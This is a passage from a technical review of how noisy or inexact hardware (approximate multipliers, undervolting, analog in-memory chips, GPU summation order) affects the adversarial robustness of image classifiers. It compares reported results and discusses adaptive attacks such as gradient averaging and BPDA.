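Random errors also make it harder to say when an attack has succeeded. If a network mislabels an image in 80% of runs, ten runs in a row will all be wrong only 11% of the time. Athalye and colleagues therefore also ran a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if all ten runs gave the wrong label. Even on this test, accuracy under activation pruning was below 10%. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may need only one wrong answer.

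Averaging gradients removes noise, but it doesn't help if the gradient is useless in every run. For example, if inflated scores make each gradient round to zero, the average of 100 gradients is also zero. The attacker then has to combine EOT with a substitute gradient, as in BPDA.

### Dropping weights at random

Samavatian and colleagues designed DNNShield after finding that fixed approximate multipliers failed against high-confidence attacks. It tries to detect adversarial images instead of restoring their correct labels. The network first processes the image normally, then again with some of its weights ignored. DNNShield adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, for a total between 0 and 2. It passes the image if the total is small and flags it if the total is large. For totals in between, it makes more runs, up to four or eight, and passes the image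 if the result is still inconclusive.

The number of ignored weights depends on how confident the network was in the first run. Confident predictions withstand more noise, so a fixed number would either miss high-confidence attacks or flag too many ordinary photographs. In DNNShield's final design, "random sparsification" means ignoring a random number of the smallest weights in each filter. Choosing the weights entirely at random sometimes removed large ones, which made DNNShield flag more than 90% of ordinary photographs.

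DNNShield flagged an average of 86% of adversarial images on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50 across 14 versions of the Carlini-Wagner and EAD attacks. It also flagged 6% of ordinary photographs. The extra runs made VGG16 take twice as long and ResNet50 about one and a half times as long on a programmable chip.

Samavatian and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade the detector. One pushed the adversarial image's class probabilities towards those of an ordinary image from the target class. The table shows how the results changed as they gave this goal more weight. The evasion column gives the share of all attempts that fooled the unprotected network and escaped detection.

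| Weight on imitation | Network | Average L2 change | Fooled the unprotected network | Of those, flagged | Evaded both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | VGG16 | 10.1 | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.01 | ResNet50 | 8.5 | 100% | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | VGG16 | 41.6 | 58% | 81% | 11% |
| 0.1 | ResNet50 | 47.0 | 31% | 39% | 19% |

The largest changes are easy to see, since an L2 norm of 47 shifts a typical pixel by about 12% of its range. But attacks reached the 16% evasion rate on ResNet50 with changes of only about 2%.

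The DNNShield paper describes an averaging attack that added the defence's noise while making the adversarial images. It reports that the attack never converged on a successful image, whether the noise depended on confidence or was fixed. It doesn't state how many runs were averaged per step or how many steps the attack took. The attack's failure is surprising, because ignoring the smallest weights should leave the gradients from different runs fairly similar.

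As described, neither attack directly minimised the difference between the normal and noisy outputs, which is what the detector measures. An attacker could add that difference, averaged over many random choices of weights, to the loss. Until someone tests such an attack, the detection rates apply mainly to attackers who ignore the detector.

### Choosing a network at random

A chip could also vary its errors by switching between several approximate multipliers. *Increasing Robustness against Adversarial Attacks through Ensemble of Approximate Multipliers* (2022) proposes using such multipliers together. An ensemble is random only if the chip selects multipliers anew for each run, since a network that uses a fixed mixture of them is deterministic.

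Even a random choice among approximate versions of a network may not help much if the versions make similar mistakes. In Casola and Della Torca's tests, more than half of the adversarial images made against one approximate version also fooled another. Samavatian and colleagues found a similar weakness in an accelerator that switches at random among up to 12 levels of numerical precision. Without any averaging, they made high-confidence adversarial images against a single precision, either 4-bit or 16-bit, and the random switching corrected fewer than 20% of the strongest ones.

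In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) show that a standard evaluation can go badly wrong when a network is both random and hard to differentiate. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changed the image but made the gradients almost useless. They then built ensembles of three such networks and picked one at random for every prediction and every gradient.

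The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last attack is a form of BPDA that skips the front end when computing gradients.

| Network | No attack | PGD | Square attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 91% | 0% | 1% | Not needed |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ordinary networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | Not needed |
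| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stopped PGD but not the square attack, which needs no gradient. Choosing a network at random stopped only the square attack, which keeps a change to the image if it lowers the true class's score. That comparison means little if each query goes to a different network. Together, the two measures stopped both attacks without making the ensemble much more robust.

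The best CIFAR-10 ensemble kept 74% accuracy under the square attack and a version of AutoAttack for random networks, which averages 20 gradients per step, compared with 71.1% for the best network on RobustBench at the time. BPDA reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 5%. The drop was larger when Boytsov and colleagues put adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends. One of these ensembles kept 90.8% under the standard attacks but 18.2% against adversarial images made using the classifiers without the front ends.

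Averaging does work when the gradients are usable. Boytsov and colleagues built further ensembles from three different architectures, all adversarially trained and without front ends. In one ensemble, the three networks had an average accuracy of 30% when attacked separately with PGD. The random ensemble kept 64% accuracy under ordinary PGD, because each step followed a different network. AutoAttack with averaged gradients reduced this to 29%, so the ensemble protected only against attackers who didn't average.

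An ensemble that chooses at random among multipliers like Ax-FPM could have both problems, because each network might mask its gradients and the random choice would disrupt query attacks. A high score under averaged PGD and the square attack would then be weak evidence of robustness. The tester would need to use BPDA with exact derivatives, averaged over the possible multipliers.

### Lowering the voltage until the chip makes mistakes

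A digital chip needs enough voltage for signals to pass through each circuit before the next clock tick. Just below that voltage, the slowest signals arrive late and some bits come out wrong. Running a chip in this range saves power and produces errors without a special multiplier. *Lower Voltage for Higher Security* proposed this method as a defence in 2021 and described the changing errors as a "moving-target defense".

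In *SecureVolt*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2023) measured these errors on an Intel processor by repeating the same multiplication at voltages 103 to 145 millivolts below normal. Different bits were wrong from run to run, and sometimes the answer was correct. They attribute the variation partly to temperature. Addition, subtraction, shifts and bitwise operations produced no errors, because their circuits are simpler and faster.

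Small changes in voltage greatly changed the error rate. About one multiplication in a billion failed at 107 millivolts below normal, and about one in 100,000 failed at 115 millivolts below. At the second rate, the small LeNet that Armeniakos and colleagues describe would have about three errors per image, and VGG-16 about 155,000. A voltage that barely affects one network could therefore ruin another.

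Islam and colleagues argue that the changing errors make it very hard to estimate the gradient, even for an attacker who knows about the defence. This is true of a single run with many errors, but an attacker can average the estimates from several runs. An attacker with the weights could also compute the gradient at normal voltage, where there are no errors, and use the undervolted chip only to check the result.

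In *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) start from the opposite premise. They cite earlier work in which errors differed from one chip to another but recurred in the same places on any one chip. They rely on this consistency to adapt the network to each chip by briefly retraining it on less than 0.6% of the training images. With errors in 2% of the values, the retraining raised the share of ordinary ImageNet photographs that the system handled correctly from 0% to 80%.

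They tested two uses of the errors. Running the network only at low voltage restored the correct label for about half of the adversarial images and used about 30% less energy. Comparing a normal run with a low-voltage run, and flagging any image whose label changed, caught 77% of attacks on a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and 90% on VGG16 for ImageNet. The second method used 70% more energy than an unprotected network, because every image needs two runs.

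Majumdar and colleagues got their robustness results by injecting errors rather than by running a chip at low voltage. When they lowered the voltage of their programmable chip far enough to cause errors, the software controlling it kept crashing, so they flipped random bits in the chip's multiply-and-add units instead. They then reproduced the effect in software for the main experiments. They used only 100 adversarial images per attack and dataset.

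In one ImageNet setting, the errors restored the correct label for about 65% of Carlini-Wagner L2 images and 38% of DeepFool images, but only 10% of FGSM images. The weak result against FGSM, a much cruder attack, suggests that the errors mostly disrupted delicate changes tuned to the exact network.

They also tested two attackers who knew about the defence. One added random errors to the network while making adversarial images, and the other used a different device with its own pattern of errors. With errors in 0.2% of values, the detector flagged 88% of the first attacker's images and 81% of the second's. At 2%, it flagged all of them, but also about one ordinary photograph in five.

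Majumdar and colleagues don't describe attacks that average over several runs at each step, or over several devices. Neither attacker had the victim's own chip. If each chip's errors do recur from run to run, an attacker with that chip is attacking a fixed function, as with the Ax-FPM, and doesn't need to average. An attacker without it could average over many simulated error patterns to find an image that the network misclassifies under most of them.

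### Measurements on an analog chip

The most direct hardware evidence comes from an analog in-memory chip, which is inherently noisy. It stores each weight as the electrical conductance of tiny devices. Applying a voltage to a device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents flowing into the same wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply and add without moving the weights out of memory.

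Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, used an IBM phase-change memory chip that can hold about 4.2 million weights. Writing a weight to the chip leaves a small error, particular to that chip, that stays until the weight is rewritten. Each read adds fresh noise, so only part of the error changes from run to run.

The experiments used a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 88.4% in software and 87.8% after retraining with simulated noise. The retrained network scored 86.6% on a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights and 84.3% on the analog chip. The attacks were PGD, the square attack and the one-pixel attack, and their success rates counted only images that the version under attack had classified correctly. All three attacks succeeded least often on the analog chip, more often on the digital accelerator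 and most often on the original software.

The comparison favoured the analog chip, because its attacker made the images on a software model of it while the other versions faced images made directly on them. Lammie and colleagues therefore repeated the PGD and one-pixel attacks on 1,000 images with the chip in the loop. For PGD, the attacker:

1. ran the image through the chip and recorded the inputs to each layer and the final scores;
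2. estimated the weights actually stored on the chip from 2,000 test multiplications on each block of memory;
3. used those weights to compute a gradient in exact arithmetic;
4. changed the image and ran it through the chip again.

This attack resembles BPDA but uses a careful estimate of the chip's real weights instead of the intended ones. It succeeded more often than the attacks made on the software model but less often than attacks on the digital accelerator. The chip was therefore more robust than the digital accelerator even against an attacker with full access to the hardware. No test has shown this for the Ax-FPM.

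The size of that gain is less clear. Lammie and colleagues plot success rates as the number of steps and the size of the change increase together, so their results don't give a robust accuracy at a standard budget. They also don't mention averaging gradients over repeated runs. Estimating the weights averages out some of the reading noise, but the recorded inputs and scores still come from single noisy runs. The failures of the square and one-pixel attacks don't show how large the gain is either, because randomness in a network's outputs can disrupt query attacks without making the network robust, as happened with Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles.

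In simulation, Lammie and colleagues compared noise that stayed fixed after the weights were written with noise that changed during use. When both kinds lowered accuracy by the same five points, attacks succeeded about equally often. If unpredictability were the main protection, the changing noise should have worked better. Noise added to a layer's outputs gave more protection than noise in the weights for the same loss of accuracy. They attributed this to the type of noise, not its location, because the effect of weight noise depends on the input and that of output noise does not.

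They argue that adversarial images made for one analog chip are specific to it and so are not useful for attacking many chips at once. Their own results weaken this claim, because images made on a general software model of the chip could also fool the real chip, though less often.

### Simulations that point to obfuscated gradients

Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, simulated similar analog hardware. Under attack, networks on the simulated analog arrays lost about 10 to 20 fewer percentage points of accuracy than the same networks in software. They attributed this benefit to noise that interferes with "the creation of useful gradients".

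That measure can mislead when the hardware also lowers clean accuracy. If clean accuracy drops from 90% to 80% and accuracy under attack stays at 10%, the loss shrinks from 80 points to 70, although the network is just as easy to fool. The remaining losses were also very large. A small VGG network on CIFAR-10 lost 68 to 72 points under PGD computed on the simulated hardware, at an L∞ budget of only 2/255.

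PGD did less damage with gradients from the simulated hardware than with gradients from the software copy, by more than 4 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 7 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Athalye and colleagues consider this a sign of obfuscated gradients. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge gradient obfuscation but count it as a defence.

They also simulated memory that makes bit errors at low voltage, and tested it only against FGSM. They calculated the gradient without the bit errors, so this was a transfer attack from an error-free network, and the attacker didn't average over runs.

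### When accidental errors help the attacker

Ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) can also give slightly different results from run to run. Many GPU programs add numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish, and the order changes the rounding. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, then −100,000,000, then 1 gives 1. If −100,000,000 and 1 are added first, the 1 is lost to rounding, and adding 100,000,000 then gives 0.

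Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, found that this alone can change a label. They tested a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs on points exactly on its decision boundary, where the score should be zero. Over 1,000 identical runs in 64-bit arithmetic, the score varied by up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in either direction. The range widened to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ when they tried every order they considered. Points further from the boundary than that always kept their label.

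Shanmugavelu and colleagues then tested networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Under one attack, a network classified an average of 316 of 500 nodes correctly. The average fell to 303 when they ran matrix multiplications on the same processor to influence the order of addition, and to 298 with the worst order their search found. They counted a label as changed only if it was wrong in at least 75% of repeated runs. They did not test image classifiers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

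When errors vary from run to run, an attacker can exploit them without changing the input. The errors don't push images towards their correct labels, so they can undo an attack that stops just past the decision boundary, but they can also cause the network to mislabel an ordinary input that lies just on the correct side.

Designers also have less control over accidental errors than over deliberate approximation. The Ax-FPM's circuit determines its errors, so a tester can reproduce them exactly, whereas errors from low voltage, analog memory or GPU scheduling depend on conditions that may change after the test.

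| Source of error | From chip to chip | From run to run | What affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-FPM | Same | Same | The circuit design |
| Low voltage, according to Majumdar and colleagues | Different | Mostly the same | Voltage and manufacturing |
| Low voltage, according to Islam and colleagues | Not compared | Different | Voltage and temperature |
| Analog memory | Different | Partly different | Writing errors, reading noise and age |
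| GPU summation order | Varies with the model of processor | Different | Other work on the processor |

An analog network's accuracy and robustness can change within days. In Lammie and colleagues' simulation, the network's clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week, as the stored weights drifted. Attacks also succeeded less often on the older network. Robustness results for such a chip should therefore include the network's age as well as the attack budget.

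### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the defender classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. Small changes to the image can alter the proportions of the labels only gradually, so a label that wins clearly is guaranteed to keep winning for all images within a certain distance of the original.

Samavatian and colleagues cite the formula for that distance from work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ at every pixel, no change with an L2 norm below

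R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the winning label. Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With a σ of 0.25, a p₁ of 0.9 and a p₂ of 0.1, R is 0.32. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

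The defender has to estimate p₁ from a limited number of runs and allow for the chance that the estimate is too high. The table shows the distance the defender could guarantee with 99.9% confidence if every run gave the same label, again with σ = 0.25.

| Runs, all with the same label | Lowest plausible p₁ | Guaranteed L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | None |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
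| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Samavatian and colleagues use the formula to explain why confident predictions tolerate more noise, but it gives DNNShield no guarantee, because DNNShield ignores weights instead of adding normally distributed noise to the image and makes at most eight noisy runs. The noise in an undervolted or analog chip also arises inside the network, and its distribution is only partly known. A chip could still speed up randomized smoothing, but the defender would have to add noise to the image and run the network hundreds or thousands of times, which would use far more energy than inexact arithmetic saves.
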